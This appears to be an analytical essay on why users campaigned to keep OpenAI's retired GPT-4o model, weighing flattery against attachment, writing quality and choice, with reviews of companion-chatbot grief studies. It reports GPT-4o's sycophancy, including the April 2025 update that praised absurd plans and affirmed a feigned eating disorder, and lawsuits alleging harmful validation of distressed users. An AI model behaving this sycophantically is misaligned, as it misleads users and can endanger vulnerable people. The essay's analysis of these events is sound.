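# Why users fight to keep retired chatbot models: flattery, attachment, writing quality or stability

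## How GPT-4o was withdrawn and what its defenders asked for

GPT-4o is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in May 2024 and used for more than a year as the standard model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after an outcry, and removed it for good in February 2026. Some of its users have campaigned to keep it since the first removal, mostly under the hashtag #Keep4o, and were still sending the company new proposals in October 2026.

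OpenAI retires models routinely, so it seems odd that people organised petitions and a vigil for GPT-4o. A common explanation is that the model flattered its users and they miss the flattery. Campaigners reject this and give other reasons. The answer matters for other products too, because a company that gives in to a demand for flattery preserves a fault, but if users want something else, dismissing the campaigns as a taste for flattery ignores their actual complaints.

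### Flattery, validation, warmth and attachment

Much of the dispute depends on a few words that people use loosely. A user might tell a chatbot that she will quit her job on Monday to live off her poetry, and ask what it thinks.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm the user more than accuracy or the user's interest warrants. If a user plans to quit their job to write poetry, "Brilliant plan. Poems this good will be paying your rent by summer" is sycophantic if the poems are ordinary, and probably even if they are superb, since poetry seldom earns that much. Validation means treating the user's feelings or ideas as legitimate, as in "It makes sense that you want out after a year like that." Validation need not be sycophantic, since this reply says nothing false and doesn't endorse the plan, but it becomes so when the idea doesn't deserve the respect. Warmth is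 a friendly, caring, informal manner. A warm reply can still challenge the plan, as in "Oh, big Monday! Before you hand in that letter, shall we work out how long your savings would last?"

Attachment is an emotional bond in which a user treats a particular model as a companion and feels its loss as the loss of a person. The bond is the user's, and a reply can only encourage it, as this one does: "I'm glad you told me first. I'll be here on Monday night, however it goes."

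One reply can do all of this at once, for example: "Oh, I love this! After the year you've had, of course you want out. Your poems are the best I've ever read, so do it, and I'll be right here on Monday." The first sentence is warm, the second validates, the praise and the "do it" are sycophantic, and the last clause invites attachment. A user who misses replies like this could be missing any of these qualities and may not know which.

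So it helps to distinguish a user's stated motive, the reason she gives in a post or survey, from her revealed preference, which is what her choices between models show. She might sincerely write that she needs GPT-4o for her novel, yet pick whichever answer praises her chapter more when she doesn't know which model wrote it.

### From release to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model could take in text, images and sound directly. At the demonstration, presenters interrupted the model mid-sentence and it laughed at jokes. That day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign from the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. The word is the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. Campaigners have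 criticised OpenAI for the post ever since. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement complained that OpenAI had marketed a companion and then called users' bond with it unhealthy.

GPT-4o remained the default model, the one a user gets without choosing, for 451 days. Apart from the original ChatGPT model, none has held that place longer, by the count of Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the movement by an independent researcher. Any model that had been the default for fifteen months would have left habits behind it, whatever its character, and this is worth remembering when people put the protests down to GPT-4o's personality. (Its character was not constant either: in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update because it had made the replies too flattering.)

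OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models the same day, without warning. Wu recounts that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* sorted them into two kinds. Some users had lost a working routine, or suspected that ChatGPT now passed their questions to cheaper models. Others felt a personal loss, including one whose post, with 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring the model back, and paying subscribers soon had it again. Within days of the removal, he wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to drop models that users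 "depended on in their workflows".

After GPT-4o was restored, other models answered some of the messages users sent to it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Automatically switching a conversation away from the model the user selected is called routing. Users noticed it late that month, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained it in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said the system might switch models in the middle of a chat on "sensitive and emotional topics", one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

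A subscriber who had picked GPT-4o could find GPT-5 answering when she began to write about a death in the family. One subscriber, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, described the menu of models as "now basically UI theater". Another user, in the OpenAI forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, claimed to have screenshots of routed prompts with nothing emotional in them, and suspected OpenAI of saving money. The screenshots, if accurate, would show that the detector rerouted prompts it should have left alone, but not why. Routing also makes it harder to tell why users objected, because it took away both the emotional replies and their control over which model answered, and a complaint could be about either.

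According to the #keep4o movement, Altman first promised plenty of notice before any retirement, then said on a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o".

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice that it would retire several models, and it singled out GPT-4o for an explanation (OpenAI, 2026). The company wrote that it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as "creative ideation" to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it had since worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls that let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not include flattery among the reasons people preferred the model, but a company would be unlikely to mention it to customers it was about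 to disappoint.

The #keep4o movement immediately objected that OpenAI had calculated the 0.1% figure from some 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from early February, added that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 models for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to change back by hand. Both objections have force, because people can't show a preference for a model they can't select, and many users keep a default without thinking about it. But the objections don't establish that GPT-4o was popular among the people who could select it, and the notice contains no separate figure for subscribers. Even so, 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people, or fewer if OpenAI counted only those who opened ChatGPT on a given day.

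OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business and education customers could still use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers tailor themselves, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old conversations remained, but new replies in them now come from newer models.

The API, the paid interface through which developers and some determined users reach a model outside the chat app, followed a different schedule. There, OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" when it has announced the model's end but the model still works, and uses "shutdown" for the day it stops. It offers dated versions of a model, which do not change, and names that point to the newest version. Campaigners cared about chatgpt-4o-latest, the version people knew from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records its removal on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o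 left the app. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a dated copy of that later GPT-4o. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024. Users could therefore still pay for a model called GPT-4o through the API, but not for the one they had talked to in the summer of 2025.

OpenAI is also retiring the remaining versions of GPT-4o. It scheduled the oldest, from launch day, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The other two, from August and November 2024, are listed on its current deprecation page for shutdown on 14 January 2027, with GPT-6 Luna as the suggested replacement. OpenAI announced the January date on 14 October, three months ahead. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. It also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown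 date.

### What campaigners asked for

The oldest petition, which asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT and the API, dates from April 2025, before the first removal. It had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026, according to 量子位. When routing began, a new petition asked OpenAI to stop substituting other models for the one users had selected. After the retirement notice, users began asking for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. *Save GPT-4o* asked OpenAI to publish them under a non-commercial research licence, and had 472 signatures by October. The older petition had a ten-month start and two waves of publicity, so the gap in signatures is weak evidence that most people wanted to go on chatting in the app and had little interest in running a model themselves.

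In the press release of 10 February, campaigners asked for restored access in the app, the release of text-only weights, and a signed public apology for broken promises, silent rerouting and mockery by OpenAI's staff. Wu documents some evidence of mockery, a post in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. The movement threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on 13 February. OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal, and on 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes.

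In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) proposed that subscribers pay an extra fee for GPT-4o. They would get a daily allowance of tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure use, with, for example, 50,000 on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. OpenAI would keep the model in the API and never update it. The group presents the lack of updates as a selling point, since customers would be paying for the model they already know.

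At the end of July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that permits commercial use. The choice of version makes sense because the API has no dated copy of it. If OpenAI could not yet decide, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete the model.

In the latest proposal, "GPT-4o archival open weights", posted on 7 October 2026, a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba asks OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. The request excludes the training data, the training process, the internal tools and the methods OpenAI used to shape the model's behaviour after its initial training. BlueBeba compares this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, and points out that OpenAI would not have to go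 on serving the model. The comparison does not reflect that OpenAI could not correct or recall the weights once it had published them, so any flaws in GPT-4o would remain in every copy.

In February, campaigners demanded access, the model's weights and an apology together, and in May they went back to asking for paid access. 量子位 describes a movement that kept asking for less, from "give it back" to "don't delete it", but the demands did not shrink that steadily. The outlet reported that OpenAI had not replied to the campaigners by 11 October. Three days later, OpenAI announced the January shutdown.

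### Five possible motives

The demands alone do not show what people want from GPT-4o. A frozen copy would equally suit a user who enjoys its praise and one who needs the same prompt to give the same kind of result next year. The possible motives are easier to tell apart by what a user would accept instead.

If users want to keep GPT-4o for its flattery, any model that flatters as much should satisfy them, and GPT-4o itself should lose its appeal once it stops flattering. Campaigners flatly deny that flattery is the motive. The #keep4o movement describes GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people, meaning that it helps them deal with a world they find hard to navigate. If users are attached to GPT-4o, a substitute with the same manners fails because it is still a different model, and making a newer model warmer might even make things worse.

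Writing quality is a more ordinary reason to keep a model. The campaign site Keep4o says the new model does not replace GPT-4o's "nuanced interaction and creative writing". A user who mainly cares about the creative writing should be happy to switch once another model writes better. A user with a stable workflow might not be, because even an improved model can disrupt prompts and habits that took months to get right. The petition *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* reflects this concern when it mentions careers, research and creative projects that people built on GPT-4o. Long notice or a fixed version would address much of these users' complaint.

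Campaigners themselves also cite the right to choose which model they use. Someone with this motive could concede that GPT-5 is better in every respect and still object to silent routing and fifteen days' notice. She might be satisfied with a menu that reliably gave her the model she selected, even if she seldom picked GPT-4o.

Most campaigners probably have more than one of these motives, but some are harder to admit than others. People readily write that they miss a good editor or resent a broken promise, and a fair number write openly that they miss a friend. Hardly anyone posts that they miss being flattered, and people who are taken in by flattery don't recognize it as flattery.

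## The view that campaigners are defending flattery

Journalists, researchers and people at OpenAI have argued that campaigners miss being flattered. The bluntest version is probably Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT*. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who sits on a well-being council that OpenAI convened, called GPT-4o "very sycophantic" and said that "it kept a lot of people glued to it". Her remarks appear in *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The report attributes both the model's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to build emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people.

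On this view, campaigners could be defending flattery without realizing it. A user whose short stories GPT-4o always called remarkable may sincerely conclude that it understands fiction. When a newer model calls the same stories uneven, she may think it is cold or a poor judge of fiction, and sign a petition to keep GPT-4o.

There is also reason to expect that GPT-4o was good at flattery. According to the Journal's report, OpenAI's researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices. If people even slightly prefer the more admiring answer, a model trained on millions of their choices will probably become more admiring. In April 2025 OpenAI made the model too flattering.

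### How the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

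The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give replies in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply to a business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the honest reply wins by 8 to 6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and with these numbers the result flips once ratings make up more than a third of the score. No one has to decide that the model should flatter people. (OpenAI has not published its real weights. It also changed the update's use of memory and of fresher data, and suspects that changes which looked good separately did the damage together.)

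OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated people in over-the-top language. OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had only the unease of a few specialists to weigh against the favourable user data. It chose HH and finished releasing it on 25 April. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

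Users began complaining at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT told him he might be closer to it than he realised. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account in an AI newsletter, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's own forum, a poster objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and called it "manipulation" rather than "refinement".

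By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

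### What the protest against flattery shows

This episode counts against the view that GPT-4o's defenders want flattery. When the model became more flattering than ever, the users who spoke up demanded less flattery.

The episode is also a problem for the opposite view, since users' thumbs-up ratings had helped produce the flattery and users had preferred HH in the test. The same people may have liked the flattery at first and complained later. A rating applies to one reply, and praise that is pleasant once may be irritating by the tenth message, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The complaints may also have come from different people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who hated HH as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and someone who enjoyed the compliments had little reason to post about it. None of this reporting shows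 whether the people who complained in April were the ones who campaigned for GPT-4o in August.

The reversal didn't remove the problem either. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal both report that OpenAI went back to a version from March 2025, which was itself sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives a version from November 2024 instead, but the Times had its account from inside the company and knew the March version's internal name, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

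The GPT-4o that people used after April was less flattering than HH but still flattering, by OpenAI's own account. The coalition that asked OpenAI for the model's weights in July 2026 wanted the March 2025 version, which is apparently the same one. The request fits the flattery view rather well, though someone who simply wanted the version she used that summer would ask for the same thing.

### What Altman and OpenAI have said about users' motives

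The best-known statement of the view comes from Altman. He told the podcaster Cleo Abram that it was great that ChatGPT was becoming "less of a yes man" and giving more critical feedback, but that it was heartbreaking to hear from users who wanted the old behaviour back (transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*, 2025). He recalled them saying things like "I've never had anyone in my life be supportive of me", and that they could see why the old behaviour was bad for other people's mental health but it had been great for theirs.

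Windows Central presented this as Altman's explanation of why people clung to older models after GPT-5 came out. But although the transcript is dated 8 August 2025, the day after the launch, Altman speaks in it of the launch as still ahead. He was probably describing reactions to earlier changes, before anyone had lost GPT-4o, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the campaign. Still, if these users could select GPT-4o at the time, they missed the way they had been treated rather than the model itself. The flattery view depends on there being some users like this, but Altman did not say how many there were.

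A week later, over dinner with reporters, he said that "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with a model, meaning one-sided bonds like those fans form with celebrities, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is Very Worried*, an account of the same remarks, adds that he also spoke of hundreds of millions of others who had no such relationship but had got used to ChatGPT's manner, and to the fact that it "would validate certain things". If he was right, a taste for validation was far more common than attachment. But a trait that nearly all users share can't by itself explain why only a small minority of them fought for GPT-4o. The campaigners must either want validation much more than other users do or differ from them in some other way.

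OpenAI was worried about attachment long before the campaign. When it tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it noticed users talking as if they had a bond with the model, including one who said "This is our last day together", and warned of "emotional reliance" (AllSides, 2024). In the passage AllSides quotes, OpenAI attributes the risk of dependence to the model's ability to complete tasks and remember details about the user, and does not mention flattery. OpenAI linked dependence to flattery after the April update, when it listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of sycophancy. In the autumn of 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. By then GPT-5, which was less validating, had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so some people seem to become attached even when they are flattered less.

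Altman also spoke later more about relationships and harm than about a wish for praise. On the October 2025 livestream, he said that some users "really love" GPT-4o and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. In February 2026, while viewers flooded another live interview with messages about the model, he said relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", according to Fortune (2026).

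The harshest comment from inside the company was the "insufficiently aligned" post by the pseudonymous roon. In a Chinese-language press release, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, the #keep4o community dates the post to 6 November 2025 and says that roon was addressing a user in visible distress. An aligned model behaves as it ought to, by the standards of its developers or of the people it affects, so roon was judging the model. People can admire a badly aligned model for its other qualities, and roon didn't say in the post what its admirers liked.

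### The lawsuits over harm

Several families have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o's validation. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed a wrongful death suit that August. PolitiFact quotes a message in which the chatbot said it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "Still listening. Still your friend." By early February 2026, a judge in California had consolidated 13 suits against OpenAI involving suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that GPT-4o put engagement above safety. OpenAI denies tuning the model for engagement and says it keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

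These are allegations, though OpenAI seems to have taken the risk seriously. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials wanted to retire GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain. The public notice did not mention this reason. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year and would appear in most cases even if it were no more likely than other models to cause delusions.

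The lawsuits concern how validation can harm a vulnerable person, and only indirectly what campaigners want. Some campaigners say the chatbot helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for the flattery view runs roughly as follows:

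1. GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic.
2. People like being affirmed.
3. Users fought for GPT-4o harder than they fought for other models.
4. So they were fighting for the affirmation.

The premises are all plausible. Altman conceded that the model was too sycophantic in the spring of 2025, although calling it "unusually" sycophantic requires a comparison with other models, and researchers have since measured several. The thumbs-up ratings and HH's popularity in testing support the second premise, and experiments on which chatbots people choose are also relevant. In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also warned OpenAI's staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. As for the third premise, OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, but the vigil was for GPT-4o.

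The size of the campaign to keep GPT-4o doesn't show that users were defending flattery. Regulars campaigning to save a pub might miss a landlord who laughs at all their jokes, but they would also lose the beer, the short walk home and the other regulars. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users likewise lost its warm manner, its recognisable prose style and the habits they had built around it over fifteen months, all at the same time.

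The argument lacks a case in which only the flattery changed. The April update comes closest. For a few days, a model otherwise much like its predecessor was far more flattering, and the users who spoke up were disgusted. Campaigners do not ask for the return of that version, known as HH, in any of their main petitions or proposals. A defender of the view can fairly answer that people who like some flattery will still object to too much. The change to GPT-5 is even less useful as a test because GPT-5 differed in its writing and reasoning as well as in how much it validated people.

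Affirmation also differs from flattery. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, told the Journal that the persona she talked to in GPT-4o made her feel affirmed and understood. The users Altman described, who had never heard a parent praise them, said something similar. Such encouragement need not be sycophantic, and Altman seemed to accept this when he said that the way OpenAI had done it was bad, but that some encouragement "might have some value". Even if affirmation was what drew people to the model, we would need more evidence to show that they wanted undeserved affirmation.

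### The reply that the label stigmatises users

Many campaigners object to the view that they are defending flattery. The #keep4o movement says OpenAI's tone shifted from "companion" to "psychosis", and that 75% of users report more human connection in their lives thanks to GPT-4o. That figure is self-reported, and people whom a model had flattered might well overrate its effect on them. Other campaigners compare the worry about GPT-4o to the old panic over violent video games.

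People who say they relied on the model to cope make this complaint most angrily. When OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1 in November 2025, one user asked why the company was "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users", as The Decoder reported. Users were objecting to having their chats routed to a different model after they vented about work or played out a violent scene in Dungeons & Dragons. Their objection also reflected a broader suspicion that OpenAI treated any strong feeling about GPT-4o as a symptom of illness.

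The stigma doesn't refute the flattery view, because an unkind description can still be accurate. But it does point to a weakness in how people use the view. If a campaigner says she valued GPT-4o for its help with her novel, someone who already believes she was flattered can take this as further proof, because a flattered person would say the same. Once people argue this way, nothing she says can count in her favour.

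## The view that campaigners are defending a relationship

Many people who posted about GPT-4o in August 2025 wrote as if someone had died. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. Another wrote a farewell to Hugh, "my ChatGPT-4o, best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", and regretted not getting to say goodbye. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes both in its study of English-language posts under the #Keep4o hashtag.

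On this view, campaigners want GPT-4o back because they are attached to a particular companion and believe it can't exist without the model. The companion usually has a name and a history with the user, which often began by accident. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and found that relationships tended to grow out of using a chatbot for something else. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, none of whom had set out to find one. Some had wanted help with job applications, others with their writing. Over months, they built up jokes, rituals and milestones with the chatbot, and several kept "memory documents" so that the companion would not lose this shared history. *A Responsive Present,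 a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, calls such users "archivists" of their companions.

Many campaigners also turned to GPT-4o for comfort. One person Lai quotes described a companion who "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". Another said that using a new model was "seriously like meeting a new person". A participant in the interview study *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described the companion "being ripped out of my arms" when the model changed. For these people, GPT-5's greater skill at mathematics doesn't make up for the loss of a particular companion.

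Lai warns that people write posts for an audience and may heighten their grief. A user who wants OpenAI to change its mind has a reason to call the loss a death rather than a nuisance. But people described the same feelings in interviews, where they had little to gain from exaggerating. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* admitted to being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and complained that GPT-5 had "no compassion" and "no warmth".

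### Grief in the first days and months

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts reacting to the loss of GPT-4o, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English, nearly all from X and dated 8 and 9 August 2025. Naito sorted each post into one of six categories: emotional attachment, criticism of how the platform is run, effects on habits and daily life, insults, performance comparisons, and other. A post counted as attachment if the writer described the model as a friend or partner, or gave it a personality and responded to its loss with emotion. Technical verdicts, jokes and passing annoyance did not count as attachment.

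By this measure, 78.4% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38.2% of the English ones. Even the English share is higher than the roughly 27% that Lai found over nine days. Six of the 150 posts mainly compared the models' performance. Naito attributes the gap to culture, saying that Japanese users, who are more likely to define themselves through their relationships, described a loss, while English speakers also protested and joked. That may be right, but the study doesn't adjust for other possible differences between the two groups, such as who uses X in each language and what for.

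The method probably overstates attachment. Naito gave each post only one category and put ambiguous posts in the more emotional one. One Japanese commenter wrote that the earlier model had felt warmer, like a friend, that its loss had made them cry all morning, and that users should be able to choose it again. This counts as attachment, although the commenter also raised warmth and choice.

The coding is also less certain than it looks. Naito and a version of GPT-5 coded the posts separately, and GPT-5 is an odd choice because the posts mourn its predecessor. Naito reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but the two coders disagreed on 18% of the posts, so their raw agreement was 82%. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, so it has to be lower than the raw agreement. For categories of these sizes it should be around 0.7, which is still decent.

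The larger problem is that the data cover only two days. People who post within 48 hours of a sudden removal are probably the most upset, and someone whose carefully tuned prompts no longer work may need weeks to find out. Naito had a good reason to stop early, since OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without announcing it, and later posts would have been reactions to a different model. But the data don't show who was still campaigning in February 2026. The study also had no category for flattery, so a user who missed being praised but described it as missing a friend would count as attached.

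Lee and colleagues covered a longer period. They gathered 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, used software to sort the threads by topic, and compared the forum before and after the release of GPT-5. Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend to the days before the release and another to the days after. A jump between the two trends, or a change in slope, suggests that the release had an effect.

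After the release, the daily share of forum threads about model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations. The share of creative threads, in which people posted songs, wedding vows and pictures of their companions, fell by 0.69 standard deviations. The forum's mood hardly changed on the day of the release, but it had been slowly improving until then and slowly worsened afterwards.

The update clearly mattered to people who had companions, but the size of the shift is hard to interpret. The topics are shares of a total, so more complaints lower the share of pictures even if people post as many pictures as before. Lee and colleagues collected their data between October and December, after ChatGPT had begun routing emotional conversations to other models, and some of the later complaints were about that. They got mainly the highest-scoring and the newest posts from Reddit, so their sample from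 before August probably leans towards popular posts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that couple pictures were prominent among the forum's most viewed posts, so some of the fall in creative sharing could come from this difference in sampling.

### Whether a companion can move to another model

Grief for a companion doesn't automatically lead to a campaign for a model. Many people try to take the companion elsewhere.

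Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people make sense of the end of a relationship with a chatbot. They used grounded theory, in which researchers start without a hypothesis, develop categories as they read, and stop when further reading adds nothing new. A language model first picked out 86,551 Reddit posts, from five forums, that seemed to be about such endings. The researchers then read about 800 of them.

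The researchers found that people often think of the companion and the platform as separate parties. The companion "runs" on ChatGPT and could run on something else, so users export chat logs and character descriptions to transfer its "essence". Their feelings after an update depend on three judgements: how much like a person the companion is, whether the loss is final, and who caused it. The researchers describe seven common combinations of these judgements. At one extreme, a user believes that the company has trapped an intact companion behind a safety filter, and keeps trying to free it. At the other, someone deletes an app they never cared much about. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easier to move on. Others could not stop, like the user who kept reloading old conversations to revive a companion, knowing that she would "glitch, and die again".

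A small minority thought the companion and the model were the same thing. One of them had "an entire AI family in 4o" and had realised that the family's counterparts in GPT-5 would have all the memories but "wouldn't be the same beings".

This minority view is the usual one in the #Keep4o posts, where Lai found that people treated their companions as inseparable from GPT-4o and seldom wrote about moving them. Lai argues that people who believe this have no way to leave, so they can only protest. Selection probably contributes too, because a user who has happily moved her companion to Claude has less reason to sign petitions about GPT-4o. The view may also be more common among GPT-4o users than it was in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, because about 98% of that study's candidate posts came from forums for Character.AI and Replika.

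Lee and colleagues interviewed several people who had tried to move their companions to another model, which campaigners say can't be done. One said that a companion now running on Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, "still says all the same things" but was "maybe a little less poetic". Another had to accept that the companion would be slightly different. Such differences are to be expected, since a character description and old chat logs carry over only part of a companion's behaviour and the new model supplies the rest. Whether the result is the same companion is partly up to the user, and someone who thinks it isn't has a straightforward reason to want GPT-4o itself.

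### Grief over Soulmate, Replika and other companions

People mourned chatbots before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023 with a week's notice to users, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, surveyed about 60 of those users for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Most experienced the closure as a literal or metaphorical death, and most tried to save their companion's personality and recreate it on another platform. One man, called Mike in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, said of his companion Anne, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." Banks's respondents knew that their companions were not people but said that their feelings were real. A few were merely disappointed, according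 to Syracuse University's account of the survey.

Replika is closer to the case of GPT-4o, because the product survived and only its behaviour changed. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes in the companion, and in 40, about having lost it altogether.

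Some of the anger was about money. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321 after the company removed a feature that people had paid for. But users also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Users on the free plan, who had never had the feature, apparently complained about this too. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

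The most recent case comes from China, where rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect on 15 July 2026. Two large chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, dropped their companion features that day. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in China, reported on a user called Li who saw their companion, based on a video game character, as a complete person. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app.

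These cases show that people can grieve for a chatbot unrelated to GPT-4o or its style. Flattery may still matter, because companion apps flatter too. Scientific American describes them as built to show empathy by agreeing with users, recalling earlier conversations and asking questions. When such an app closes, its users lose the agreement, the memory and the attention together.

### Does the bond depend on flattery?

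Experiments give better evidence because the researchers choose what changes. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn their original companion. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. The average fell to 39 when the company also offered to restore the old version, so the offer helped, but people were still upset that the change had happened.

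In another experiment, with 302 users, the imagined updates were improvements. The mourning score was 21 when the companion had become better at understanding language, not much above the 14 when it was unchanged. But the score was 40 when the new abilities let the companion talk to more than 8,000 other users and be "deeply in love" with over 600 of them.

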